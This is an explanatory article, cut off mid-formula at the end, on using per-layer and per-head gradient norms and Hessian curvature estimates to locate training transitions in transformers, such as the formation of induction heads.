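# Using layer-by-layer curvature and gradient statistics to locate transitions inside transformers

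## What would it mean to locate a transition inside a transformer?

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly those probabilities fit real text. For most of training, the loss falls slowly and smoothly. Sometimes, though, the network suddenly acquires a new ability, or the loss jumps and training becomes unstable. A transition is a rapid change of this kind, either in what the network computes or in its stability.

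A loss curve or a test of the ability will usually show that a transition has happened. Finding where in the network it happened is harder, because a transformer has many components and nearly all of them change at every training step. One possible method uses derivatives of the loss. The first derivative with respect to a weight measures how strongly training pushes on that weight, and the second measures how quickly that push changes as the weight moves. Researchers can compute both for a single layer, attention head or matrix, in the hope that the values stand out where the transition takes place.

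### The parts that hold weights

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the components in the order a token passes through them. The first is the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The residual stream is a running sum with one vector per position in the text, and each position starts with the embedding vector of its token. Every later component reads from this sum and adds its output back to it. The stream does no processing itself. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, in which whatever an early layer writes stays available to every later layer unless some component deletes it.

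A standard transformer layer has an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block has several heads that work in parallel, each with four matrices. The query matrix turns the vector at the current position into a query, and the key matrix turns the vector at each position up to and including the current one into a key. The match between the query and each key gives a score, and a softmax turns these scores into positive attention weights that sum to one. The value matrix turns the vector at each of these positions into a value, and the output matrix writes the weighted sum of the values into the stream at the current position.

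The four matrices form two pairs. Query-key (QK) weights determine which earlier tokens a head attends to, and value-output (VO) weights determine what the head copies from them. Within each pair, only the product of the two matrices affects what the head computes.

The MLP has two matrices with a non-linear function between them and works on one position at a time. Modern models place layer normalization before each block. It rescales the stream's vector to a standard size, then applies a learned scale, and often a learned shift, to each entry. At the end, an output layer, also called the unembedding, turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

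A parameter block can be any group of these weights, such as a whole layer, one head, or one head's query matrix. The choice of block limits what a measurement can reveal. For example, a single number for a whole layer combines heads that may be doing unrelated things.

### The induction circuit

The transition that researchers have studied most closely produces the induction circuit, a mechanism made of two attention heads. Given the sequence A B C A B, the circuit predicts that the next token is C, because C followed B earlier.

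1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. At the third position, where the token is C, the stream now also carries the information "the token before this one was B".
2. In a later layer, an induction head forms a query at the final position from the current token, B. Its keys draw on what the previous-token head wrote, so the third position matches.
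3. The induction head attends to the third position, copies the token it finds there, C, and raises the score of C as the next token.

Each head thus needs both its QK and its VO weights. The first head's QK weights pick out the previous position, and its VO weights pass on that token's identity. The second head's QK weights compare that identity with the current token, and its VO weights copy the token at the matching position. Elhage and colleagues found this circuit in a two-layer model without MLPs and showed that it also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help.

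A standard one-layer model cannot form this circuit. A head computes its attention score from the vectors at only two positions, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The score cannot depend on the preceding token's identity unless an earlier head has written that identity into one of those vectors.

### How the transition looks from outside

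Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They mainly measured in-context learning, or how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near its start, by comparing the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th. Early in training the gap was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms). It grew to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve also has a visible bump there, where the loss falls more steeply. This is the only place where the curve departs from its steady flattening. One-layer models showed no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

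The losses on individual tokens are consistent with this explanation. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the model became much better across the window at predicting the last piece of "Dursleys", because the name had occurred before. It became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", as a copying mechanism would, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The position of the window varies more between training setups than those first results suggested. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size B (texts per update) and the context size C (tokens per text). They found that induction heads appear after about e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38 tokens. Predicted and observed points correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and including model size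 did not significantly improve the prediction. With contexts of 1,024 tokens, the formula puts the transition near 46 million tokens for a batch of 16 and near 410 million for a batch of 512. The run with the smaller batch therefore reaches the transition earlier in tokens but later in updates, after roughly 2,800 updates compared with 780.

Smaller steps occur before and around the bump. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only model with about three million parameters and divided its training into five stages. They placed a boundary wherever the curve of the local learning coefficient, which measures how much the weights can vary without raising the loss, levelled off. They looked for what the model had acquired in each stage only after setting these boundaries.

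| Stage | Training steps | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Bigrams: the model predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens; position starts to matter |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop in the first layer |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads develop in the second layer; in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | 17,000 onward | Convergence, with no further significant change found |

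Other random seeds gave similar divisions, but Hoogland and colleagues offer the sequence as a case study and do not expect every transformer to follow it. In LM2, the heads that later formed the circuit had already begun to read from and write to a shared part of the residual stream, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. This matters for locating the transition because the change visible in LM4 had been developing for several thousand steps.

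### Gradient and curvature on two weights

We can define the statistics using a two-layer network with one weight in each layer, a and b. Suppose the input is 1 and the output is the product ab. If the target is also 1, the squared-error loss is L = ½(ab − 1)².

The gradient is the vector of first derivatives of the loss, and the gradient norm is its length. Here the derivatives are (ab − 1)b for the first layer and (ab − 1)a for the second. At a = 2 and b = 1 they equal 1 and 2, so the norm is 1 for the first layer, 2 for the second and √5, about 2.24, for the whole network.

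The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. It gives the loss's curvature, which is how fast the slope changes along any direction in weight space. In a transformer, the Hessian can be divided into blocks, each a large matrix. A diagonal block describes curvature within one parameter block, and a cross-layer block describes how changing one layer's weights alters the gradient for another layer's weights. The Hessian has four entries for a model with two weights and about nine trillion for the three-million-parameter model above, so in practice researchers estimate summaries of it.

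| Quantity | Formula | At a = 2, b = 1 | At a = b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, first and second layer | (ab − 1)b and (ab − 1)a | 1 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Diagonal blocks, first and second layer | b² and a² | 1 and 4 | 0 and 0 |
| Cross-layer block | 2ab − 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Trace | a² + b² | 5 | 0 |
| Eigenvalues | | 5.85 and −0.85 | 1 and −1 |

The trace is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, so the traces of the layers' own blocks add up to the trace of the whole matrix. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature along the most steeply curved direction, and it doesn't add up this way. In the example it is 5.85, which is more than the sum of the two layers' own curvatures because the cross-layer block also contributes. Authors use "sharpness" for both quantities, so two papers can appear to disagree when they report different measurements.

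The chain rule splits the curvature of the loss into two parts. If the loss is g(h(w)), where h is the network's output and g measures the error, then the second derivative for a single weight is g″·(h′)² + g′·h″. The first term, the Gauss-Newton part, uses only first derivatives of the network's output. The second term, the remainder, is the network's own second derivative multiplied by the slope of the error. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) derive the same split for any number of weights in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*. The usual error measures are convex in the output, so g″ is never negative and the Gauss-Newton part cannot curve downward in any direction. At a = 2, b = 1, the cross-layer value of 3 splits into a Gauss-Newton share of ab = 2 and a remainder of ab − 1 = 1. The diagonal blocks belong entirely to the Gauss-Newton part, and all of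 the negative curvature comes from the remainder.

Fisher information is another way to compute the same quantity. One draws labels from the model's own predictions, computes the gradient for each, and averages the products of pairs of gradient entries. For cross-entropy (the usual loss for language models) and for squared error, the result equals the Gauss-Newton matrix. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses this equivalence to approximate the Hessian. Many implementations substitute the real labels because those gradients are already available. This gives a different matrix, the "empirical Fisher", and *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) warns that it can behave very differently in optimization. In the two-weight network, the fit is exact wherever ab = 1, so every real-label gradient is zero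 and the empirical Fisher is zero too, even though the loss still curves.

The last column of the table describes a saddle, a point with zero gradient from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The loss falls if a and b grow together from zero, and rises if one grows while the other turns negative. Both diagonal blocks are zero here, so measuring curvature one layer at a time would show a flat landscape. The Gauss-Newton part is also zero, and only the cross-layer block shows the direction in which the loss falls.

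Saddles offer a simple account of sudden learning. In deep linear networks (stacks of layers with no non-linear function between them), training can linger near one saddle, escape quickly, and slow down again near the next. This account fits language models only loosely. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post accompanying the work of Hoogland and colleagues, notes that in realistic models the loss curve lacks the series of flat stretches that this pattern would produce, and that gradients stay well away from zero throughout training.

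### Three questions inside "locating"

Locating a transition can mean finding when it happened, which component changed, or which component caused the change. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Timing a transition does not require dividing the network into parts. A loss curve, a test score or the gradient norm of the whole model may be enough, though different measures give different dates. Aoyama and colleagues found, for example, that the scores of individual heads rise slightly before the model starts to complete repeated sequences correctly. Whole-model curvature can also fail to show when transitions happen. In a transformer trained on linear regression problems, Hoogland and colleagues found that Hessian statistics did not show the clear stage boundaries that the local learning coefficient showed.

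Some theoretical work uses "phase transition" for an abrupt change as the amount of training data increases, rather than as training proceeds. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, studied a one-layer network learning to copy the previous token. With softmax attention, the loss dropped abruptly once the training set reached about 300 examples, while with linear attention, which omits the softmax, the copying pattern emerged gradually. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, likewise asked how many samples a model needs before its heads take on distinct roles. This kind of threshold concerns what can be learned from a given amount of data, regardless of the path the optimizer takes. When a model sees fresh data at every step, however, training time and the amount of data grow together, so their effects are hard to separate.

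To find which component changes, one has to measure the components separately. Olsson and colleagues scored every head for induction behaviour, which works if one already knows what to look for. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, instead tracked a general measure of complexity for each head of the two-layer model. Gradients and curvature for separate blocks also require no prior description of the ability. However, a head's behaviour can change without its weights changing. An induction head computes its keys from the residual stream, so its attention pattern can sharpen because a previous-token head has begun to write something useful there. A behavioural score would then identify the induction head as the component that changed, while a record of weight changes would identify the previous-token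 head.

Cause is the hardest of the three to establish. Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small attention-only models and found that almost all in-context learning disappeared. This is strong evidence that the models need induction heads for in-context learning, but much weaker evidence that the heads set off the transition. The researchers note that the transition may instead come from the model learning to combine layers through the residual stream, with induction heads as one of several results. They also altered the architecture to see whether the transition would move, which comes closer to testing cause.

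The two-weight network shows how a gradient can mislead on this point. If training starts at a = 0 and b = 0.1, the gradient is −0.1 for the first layer and exactly zero for the second. Only a will move on the next step, so a layer-by-layer reading attributes all of the change to the first layer. But the size of that layer's gradient comes entirely from b, the second layer's weight. If b were held at zero, a would receive no gradient, however long training ran.

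## How are gradients and curvature measured for a single layer or head?

Measuring the gradient norm of a single head takes almost no extra computation. Backpropagation gives the derivative for every weight in a single backward pass, so researchers only have to select the head's entries and compute their norm. Curvature takes more work, because researchers have to multiply the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, by chosen vectors and infer its properties from the results.

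### Multiplying the Hessian by a vector

A Hessian-vector product, Hv, is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction v. To compute it exactly, one takes the dot product of the gradient with v, then differentiates that number with respect to every weight. This takes two backpropagation passes.

Setting every entry of v outside one head's weights to zero restricts the product Hv to that head. The head's entries of Hv then depend only on its diagonal block, and the remaining entries come from the blocks that couple the head to other weights. In the two-weight network at a = 2, b = 1, the Hessian is [[1, 3], [3, 4]]. Multiplying it by (1, 0), which selects the first layer, gives (1, 3), where 1 is the layer's own curvature and 3 is the cross-layer block.

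Exact products are awkward in modern training code, because fast attention routines such as Flash Attention don't support second derivatives. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Why Transformers Need Adam*, had to go back to a slower form of attention. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, avoid second derivatives altogether. They move the weights a small distance ε along v, compute the gradient, do the same in the opposite direction, and divide the difference:

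Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε

Here θ stands for all the weights. If ε is too large, the Hessian changes between the two points. If ε is too small, the two gradients are nearly equal and rounding errors dominate their difference. For 32-bit arithmetic, Granziol and Juarev derive a best ε of about 0.001 to 0.01. In their tests on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the large isolated eigenvalues were clear for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001 but disappeared at 0.01. Trying several values is therefore safer than trusting the formula. A value that works for the whole model may also be wrong for one head, because a vector of the same length is spread over far fewer weights and changes each one more.

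### Estimating the trace

Hutchinson's method estimates the trace from random probe vectors whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability. For each probe v, one computes v·Hv, then averages the results. Take the matrix H = [[3, 1], [1, −1]], whose trace is 3 − 1 = 2:

| Probe v | Hv | v·Hv |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 0) | 4 |
| (1, −1) | (2, 2) | 0 |

The mean is 2, as it should be. The other two possible probes reverse both signs and give the same values. In this example, v·Hv = 3v₁² − v₂² + 2v₁v₂. Since v₁² and v₂² always equal 1, the diagonal entries always contribute 2. The off-diagonal entries contribute +2 or −2, which averages to zero but makes each estimate wrong by 2. In a large matrix, every off-diagonal entry adds this kind of noise.

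The trace alone doesn't show whether the loss curves downward in some directions. In the example, H has a positive trace, but its eigenvalues are about 3.24 and −1.24, so the loss curves downward in one direction. A loss with Hessian [[1, 0], [0, 1]] has the same trace and curves upward in every direction.

Wang and colleagues applied Hutchinson's method to single heads by treating the loss as a function of that head's weights alone. They used 100 text samples and 50 probes, and found that using fewer samples or probes mainly made the estimates noisier. A shortcut is to estimate all heads at once by using probes v that cover the whole model, multiplying v and Hv entry by entry, and adding up the results within each head. These estimates are correct on average, but the entries of H that couple each head to the rest of the model also add noise.

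### Finding the largest eigenvalue and the whole spectrum

Power iteration finds the largest eigenvalue of H by starting with any vector, multiplying it by H, rescaling it to length 1 and repeating. The component along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue grows fastest and eventually dominates. With the matrix above and a start at (1, 0), the eigenvalue estimates are 3, 3.2 and 3.23, approaching 3.24. For a single head, the method also sets the entries outside that head back to zero after every multiplication.

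"Largest" here means largest in absolute value, so the method can return a negative eigenvalue. If the largest positive and most negative eigenvalues have the same absolute value, the method may never converge. At the saddle of the two-weight network, where the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, an iteration that starts at (1, 0) alternates between the two axes forever. This can matter early in training, since Zhang and colleagues found spectra roughly symmetric around zero at initialization. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) reports that iterative methods of this kind can need hundreds of Hessian-vector products and sometimes fail to converge.

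Lanczos quadrature estimates the whole spectrum, meaning how many eigenvalues lie near each value:

1. Start from a random probe of length 1 and multiply it by H.
2. Remove from the result its components along the vectors already found, rescale what is left, and multiply again. Repeat for m steps.
3. Collect the coefficients from these steps in a small m × m matrix and compute its eigenvalues. They approximate eigenvalues of H, most accurately at the two ends of the spectrum.
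4. Give each one a weight, the squared first entry of its eigenvector in the small matrix. Average over several probes and smooth the result into a curve.

For the example matrix, the probe (1, 1), rescaled to length 1, puts a weight of 0.72 on the eigenvalue 3.24 and 0.28 on −1.24. The probe (1, −1) swaps these weights. The average weight is one half for each eigenvalue, which is correct because each occurs once. Unlike the trace, the spectrum shows that one eigenvalue is negative.

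Zhang and colleagues ran this procedure on separate parameter blocks, such as the query matrix of one layer, with 100 steps and 10 probes. On a model with 75,000 weights, small enough to compute the true spectrum, the estimate for the whole model was accurate. Rounding errors gradually stop the vectors in step 2 from being perpendicular, which can still produce false copies of eigenvalues. Making the vectors perpendicular again at each step fixes this but requires keeping all of them in memory.

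### Batch noise and clipping in gradient norms

Training computes each gradient on a batch, a random sample of the data, so a measured gradient norm contains noise. Let G be the average gradient over all the data, g the gradient of a batch of B examples, and V the noise variance, which is the average squared distance of a single example's gradient from G. Then

E‖g‖² = ‖G‖² + V / B

where E denotes the average over possible batches. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) derives the formula from the fact that averaging B independent examples divides the variance by B. If the batch comes from a fixed dataset of N examples without repetition, the noise term shrinks by a further factor of 1 − (B − 1)/(N − 1), as *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) shows. In language-model training N is usually so large that this makes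 little difference.

The formula holds for each head or layer separately, with its own G and V. Suppose a head has ‖G‖ = 0.1 and V = 10. A batch of 100 gives a typical norm of √(0.01 + 0.1) ≈ 0.33, and a batch of 10,000 gives about 0.10. Switching from the smaller batch to the larger one during training would therefore reduce this head's gradient norm by about two thirds, even though the head itself had not changed.

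Noise also makes up a larger share of the expected squared gradient norm as training proceeds. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) measured the noise scale, V/‖G‖², which is the batch size at which noise and the true gradient contribute equally to that norm. In an older, recurrent language model, the noise scale was about 1,000 tokens early in training and averaged about 150,000 over the whole run. With a batch of 100,000 tokens, noise would make up about 1% of the expected squared norm early in training and 60% at the average noise scale. Cutting the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16 raised the noise scale about 16-fold, and reversing the change returned it to roughly its old value. A bend in a layer's gradient norm may therefore reflect the training schedule.

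Taking the dot product of a head's gradients from two independent batches removes the noise on average. The noise in the two gradients is unrelated, so the expected dot product is exactly ‖G‖², the squared norm of the head's true gradient.

Gradient clipping distorts each layer's gradient norm unless the norm is recorded before clipping. When the norm of the whole gradient exceeds a threshold, often 1.0, the training code scales every entry down by the same factor. Suppose two layers have gradient norms of 0.6 and 0.8, for a total of 1.0. If the first layer's norm jumps to 6, the total becomes 6.05, and clipping reduces the two norms to 0.99 and 0.13. Norms recorded after clipping would show a modest rise in the first layer and a collapse in the second, even though the second layer's gradient did not change. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Sophia* that clipping at 1.0 occurred frequently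 with AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models.

### Estimating curvature from squared gradients

The noise formula also leads to a cheap estimate of curvature. Suppose one replaces the real next tokens with tokens drawn at random from the model's own predictions. The expected gradient is then zero, because the model's probabilities already match the source of the labels. With G = 0, multiplying the formula by B leaves only V, which is now the average squared gradient under the model's own labels. That is the trace of the Fisher information, or equivalently of the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian. For any parameter block,

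trace of the Gauss-Newton part ≈ B × ‖gradient of the block with sampled labels‖²

Liu and colleagues call the entry-by-entry version the Gauss-Newton-Bartlett estimator. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, notes the practical advantage of needing only the gradient of the averaged loss, not a separate gradient for each example. *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) divides the result by the number of weights and uses this average to compare types of blocks. Like the Gauss-Newton part, the estimate cannot show downward curvature.

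This "curvature" is a squared gradient norm. It uses different labels from the training gradient, but both signals pass backward through the same later layers, and large weights there enlarge both. Wherever the gradient of the two-weight network isn't zero, the layers' gradients are in the ratio b : a and their curvatures in the ratio b² : a², so measuring curvature adds nothing to the comparison of the two layers. The two measures are less closely related in a real model, where gradients from different examples and tokens point in different directions. Even so, a head that stands out on both measures is much weaker evidence than two independent results would be. Hutchinson's method is a better check because it includes the part of the Hessian that this curvature leaves out, though it gives nearly the same answer where that part is small.

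The estimate requires sampled labels. With real labels, G is usually not zero, and the estimate becomes B‖G‖² + V, which grows with the batch size. For a batch of 100 copies of the single example in the two-weight network, at a = 2, b = 1, sampled labels give the correct curvatures of 1 and 4 on average, while real labels give 100 and 400. The loss falls steeply during a transition, so a block's G may grow, and with real labels this can make the curvature appear to rise when only the gradient has.

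Averaging the squared gradients of single examples removes the dependence on batch size, but with real labels it gives the empirical Fisher. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, show that this matrix approaches the true Fisher near a minimum only if the model can represent the true distribution and has enough data to find it. They also note that using sampled labels takes no more computation. *HELENE* (2024), an optimizer for fine-tuning language models, still uses real labels to avoid sampling noise, and its paper claims that the estimate converges to the true diagonal of the Hessian as the batch grows. The analysis by Kunstner and colleagues contradicts this as a general rule.

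### What is feasible on large models

The cost depends mostly on how many Hessian-vector products a method needs and how much text goes into each one.

| Measurement | Model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Spectra of selected blocks and of the whole model, 100 steps and 10 probes | GPT-2, 125 million weights | About 7 days on one A100 GPU |
| Spectra of half the blocks, 10 steps and 1 probe | BERT, 40 million weights | 20 seconds on one V100 GPU |
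| Squared-gradient estimate at every tenth update | GPT-2, 770 million weights | About 5% more training time |
| One Hessian-vector product by finite differences | Qwen, 32 billion weights | 22 seconds on 8 GPUs |
| Critical sharpness | OLMo-2, 7 billion weights | 5–6 passes without backpropagation |

All of these measurements use only a sample of the training data. Zhang and colleagues calculated that one product over all nine billion tokens of their GPT-2 training text would take about nine days on eight A100 GPUs, so they used a batch of about 246,000 tokens. Small samples may be enough, at least for a whole model, since the spectrum of Pythia-160M hardly changed when Granziol and Juarev used 30 times as much data.

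The finite-difference method suits large models because each GPU can shift its own share of the weights without collecting the rest. Granziol and Juarev used it to estimate a spectrum for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. They ran only 10 Lanczos steps, on 64-token sequences, and describe the result as indicative.

Kalra and colleagues measured curvature in OLMo-2 with critical sharpness, which can be computed without Hessian-vector products. They take the optimizer's next update and search for the smallest learning rate at which it would raise the loss, first by doubling or halving the rate and then by narrowing the interval. Critical sharpness is 2 divided by that learning rate. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, it equals an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by how closely the gradient lines up with each eigenvector. In the two-weight network this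 average is 5.8, just under the largest eigenvalue of 5.85. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) uses a different substitute for the largest eigenvalue, based on perturbing the weights. It closely followed the true value through the training of a 14-million-parameter model.

Critical sharpness can jump without a jump in curvature. In small image classifiers trained on the full dataset at every step, Kalra and colleagues saw critical sharpness stay nearly constant and then rise abruptly, while the largest eigenvalue increased gradually. Their formula attributes such a gap to the gradient, which at first has little overlap with the most curved direction. Someone looking for a transition could mistake the jump for a sudden change in the landscape. Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness only for whole models. Setting the update to zero outside one head would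 give a measurement for that head, but they did not test this.

Measuring every head separately is still slow at this scale. At 22 seconds per product, 50 probes take about 18 minutes for one head, so a model with 1,000 heads would need nearly 13 days for a single checkpoint. Probes that cover the whole model cut this to about 18 minutes but make each head's estimate noisier. The squared-gradient method needs only one backward pass per batch for all heads, so it is the easiest to repeat at the many checkpoints needed to follow a transition.

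## How does curvature differ between embedding, attention, MLP and normalization weights?

A transformer's weights differ greatly in curvature even when no transition is under way. On average, normalization weights have the highest curvature and embedding weights the lowest, with the attention and MLP matrices in between. Most of the evidence comes from research on optimizers, which began with the question of why stochastic gradient descent (SGD) usually trains transformers much worse than Adam, the basis of AdamW. SGD does about as well as Adam on convolutional networks, an older kind of image model. SGD multiplies the whole gradient by a single learning rate, while Adam also divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient.

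### Similar whole-model spectra, different blocks

Zhang and colleagues looked for the reason in the Hessian by comparing two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, with several transformers, including GPT-2, BERT and the image model ViT-base. The Hessian spectra of the whole models looked much alike. In both kinds of network, most of the negative eigenvalues disappeared during training, leaving a dense bulk and a few large outliers.

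The spectra of the embedding, attention and MLP blocks differed widely in BERT, whereas the convolution layers in VGG16 had similar spectra.

A small example explains how both findings can hold. Zhang and colleagues built two quadratic losses by dividing the same nine eigenvalues among three blocks in different ways:

| Arrangement | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different blocks | 1, 2, 3 | 99, 100, 101 | 4998, 4999, 5000 |
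| Similar blocks | 1, 99, 4998 | 2, 100, 4999 | 3, 101, 5000 |

The whole-model spectrum is the same in both rows, but plain gradient descent did much worse than a simplified Adam in the first arrangement and about as well in the second. With a single learning rate, training diverges along the steepest direction if the rate exceeds 2/5000, so progress along the flattest direction is slow in either arrangement. Separate learning rates help in the first arrangement because steps in block 1 can safely be much larger than in block 3. In the second, every block contains both a very flat and a very steep direction, so separate rates give little advantage.

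### How far apart the blocks are

To put a number on these differences, Zhang and colleagues computed the Jensen-Shannon distance between the spectra of every pair of blocks, then averaged over the pairs. The usual definition treats each spectrum as a probability distribution. For two spectra P and Q, with M halfway between them,

distance² = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) is the average of log(P/M) over eigenvalues drawn from P. With base-2 logarithms, identical spectra have a distance of 0 and spectra with no overlap have a distance of 1. If one block has half its eigenvalues at 0 and half at 1, and another has half at 0 and half at 10, the distance is √0.5, or about 0.71.

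| Network | Average distance between blocks |
|---|---|
| ResNet18 and VGG16 | About 0.1 each |
| GPT-2, already trained | 18.84 |
| MLP-Mixer, an image model without attention | 34.90 |
| BERT | 53.38 |
| GPT-2 | 83.23 |
| ViT-base | 286.41 |

Except for the trained GPT-2, these are values at initialization. They are far above 1, so they must be on an unusual scale, which the paper does not specify. The gap between convolutional networks and transformers is obvious, but the ratio of 286 to 53 has no clear meaning. The values also depend on the method used to estimate the spectra. A quicker, rougher estimate gave 99 for BERT and 0.36 for ResNet18. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the runs to obtain error bars, and they left out the normalization layers for BERT.

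The differences shrink with training. The distance for GPT-2 fell from 83 to 19, although part of that drop may come from using a fine-tuning dataset for the second measurement. Zhang and colleagues followed ViT-base through a single training run, which gives a cleaner comparison, and its blocks also became more alike. When they switched from AdamW to SGD halfway through, SGD did better than when they used it from the start. They suspect this is common but tested few models.

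### An order by type of weight

A distance between spectra doesn't reveal which block is sharper. *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* provides an order. Its measure is the squared-gradient estimate, averaged over all weights of one type in every layer. The main experiments trained GPT-2 small and a LLaMA model with 237 million parameters for 50,000 steps on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Both models showed the same order, given here with the approximate number of weights of each type in GPT-2 small:

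| Type, from lowest to highest average sharpness | Number of weights | Learning-rate multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 39 million | 10 |
| Query-key (QK) | 14 million | 8 |
| MLP | 57 million | 6 |
| Value-output (VO) | 14 million | 4 |
| Normalization | 19,000 | 1 |

The largest gaps in sharpness are at the two ends of the order, between embedding and QK weights and between VO and normalization weights. The order appeared within the first 1,000 steps, while the learning rate was still rising to its peak, and lasted for the rest of training. It holds for averages over many layers, so a particular head can depart from it. Sharpness varies especially widely among embedding weights, from high for frequent tokens to low for rare ones.

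Ranking blocks by total curvature (the trace) can give a different order than ranking them by average curvature per weight, because blocks differ in size. A normalization layer in GPT-2 small has 768 weights, while a 768 × 768 attention matrix has about 590,000. If the two had the same trace, the normalization layer's average would be 768 times higher.

The study found no clear trend across depth, but it checked this in only one trained model, the eight-layer LLaMA. The MLP holds about three quarters of each layer's weights, so a layer average could also hide a trend confined to the attention weights.

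The last column of the table comes from an experiment that used this order to set learning rates. After the first 1,000 steps or so, the researchers raised AdamW's learning rate for every type except normalization, and raised it most for the flattest types. Models then reached a given loss in roughly half the steps. In the 237-million-parameter LLaMA, the change lowered the final loss from 2.834 to 2.784. Doubling the learning rate of only the normalization weights raised it slightly, from 2.834 to 2.837.

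This shows that most types of weight can take larger steps than AdamW normally gives them. It is weaker evidence for the exact order, because all three sets of multipliers tested followed it. With Adam-mini, an optimizer that shares one learning rate among many weights, the best multipliers were 4 for embedding, MLP and VO weights but only 1 for QK weights, which doesn't match the order.

### Gradient norms differ between blocks too

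In *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization*, Tomihari and Sato (2025) found that gradient norms during fine-tuning varied much more between blocks in RoBERTa, a text transformer, than in ResNet18. RoBERTa blocks with large gradient norms also tended to have a large top Hessian eigenvalue.

They explain this link with an approximation. Near a minimum, the gradient is roughly the Hessian multiplied by the displacement from that minimum. If blocks interact little, a block's gradient norm is at most its top eigenvalue times the length of its displacement. A sharp block can therefore have a large gradient even if its weights are no further from their final values than those of other blocks. Block size did not explain the pattern, since top eigenvalues did not correlate with the number of weights.

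The position of layer normalization also matters. Instead of normalizing before each attention or MLP block (Pre-LN), RoBERTa follows an older design that normalizes after adding the block's output to the residual stream (Post-LN). Tomihari and Sato measured inequality between gradient norms with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all values are equal and approaches 1 when a few dominate:

| RoBERTa version | Gini coefficient |
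|---|---|
| Pre-LN, random weights | 0.880 |
| Post-LN, random weights | 0.941 |
| Post-LN, trained weights | 0.944 |

In a Post-LN model, the backward signal passes through every normalization step. Each step rescales the signal by a factor that depends on the input, and these factors multiply from layer to layer. A Pre-LN model has a direct path around the normalization steps. This difference may explain why RoBERTa's gradients were smaller near the input, while the LLaMA model, which is Pre-LN, showed no clear trend in sharpness with depth. The comparison is only suggestive, because one study measured gradients and the other measured sharpness.

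Training left the inequality in RoBERTa's gradients almost unchanged, while Zhang and colleagues found that Hessian differences shrank in other models. A curvature baseline may therefore change differently from a gradient baseline.

### Where the differences come from

Curvature differs between these weights partly because a transformer multiplies them together. Suppose an output y is the product of several weights and the loss depends only on y. The derivative of the loss with respect to one weight is then proportional to y divided by that weight, so smaller weights have larger gradients and higher curvature, as in the two-weight network.

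*The Sharpness Disparity Principle* extends this reasoning to whole blocks. It derives upper bounds on a block's average sharpness that are inversely proportional to the number of weights and to their squared norm. Normalization layers have few weights, and their norm stayed below that of the matrices and fell during training, which is consistent with their high sharpness. But upper bounds alone do not prove how the blocks rank in sharpness. They also do not explain why QK weights are flatter than VO weights, a difference that depends on the softmax in attention.

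Zhang (2026), in *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, a summary of the doctoral thesis by the lead author of the 2024 study, traces the differences partly to that softmax and partly to unequal token frequencies, which affect the output layer. The second effect follows from the formula for cross-entropy. In the output layer, each vocabulary token has its own row of weights. The curvature of that row is the average, over all positions in the text, of

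p(1 − p) × ‖x‖²

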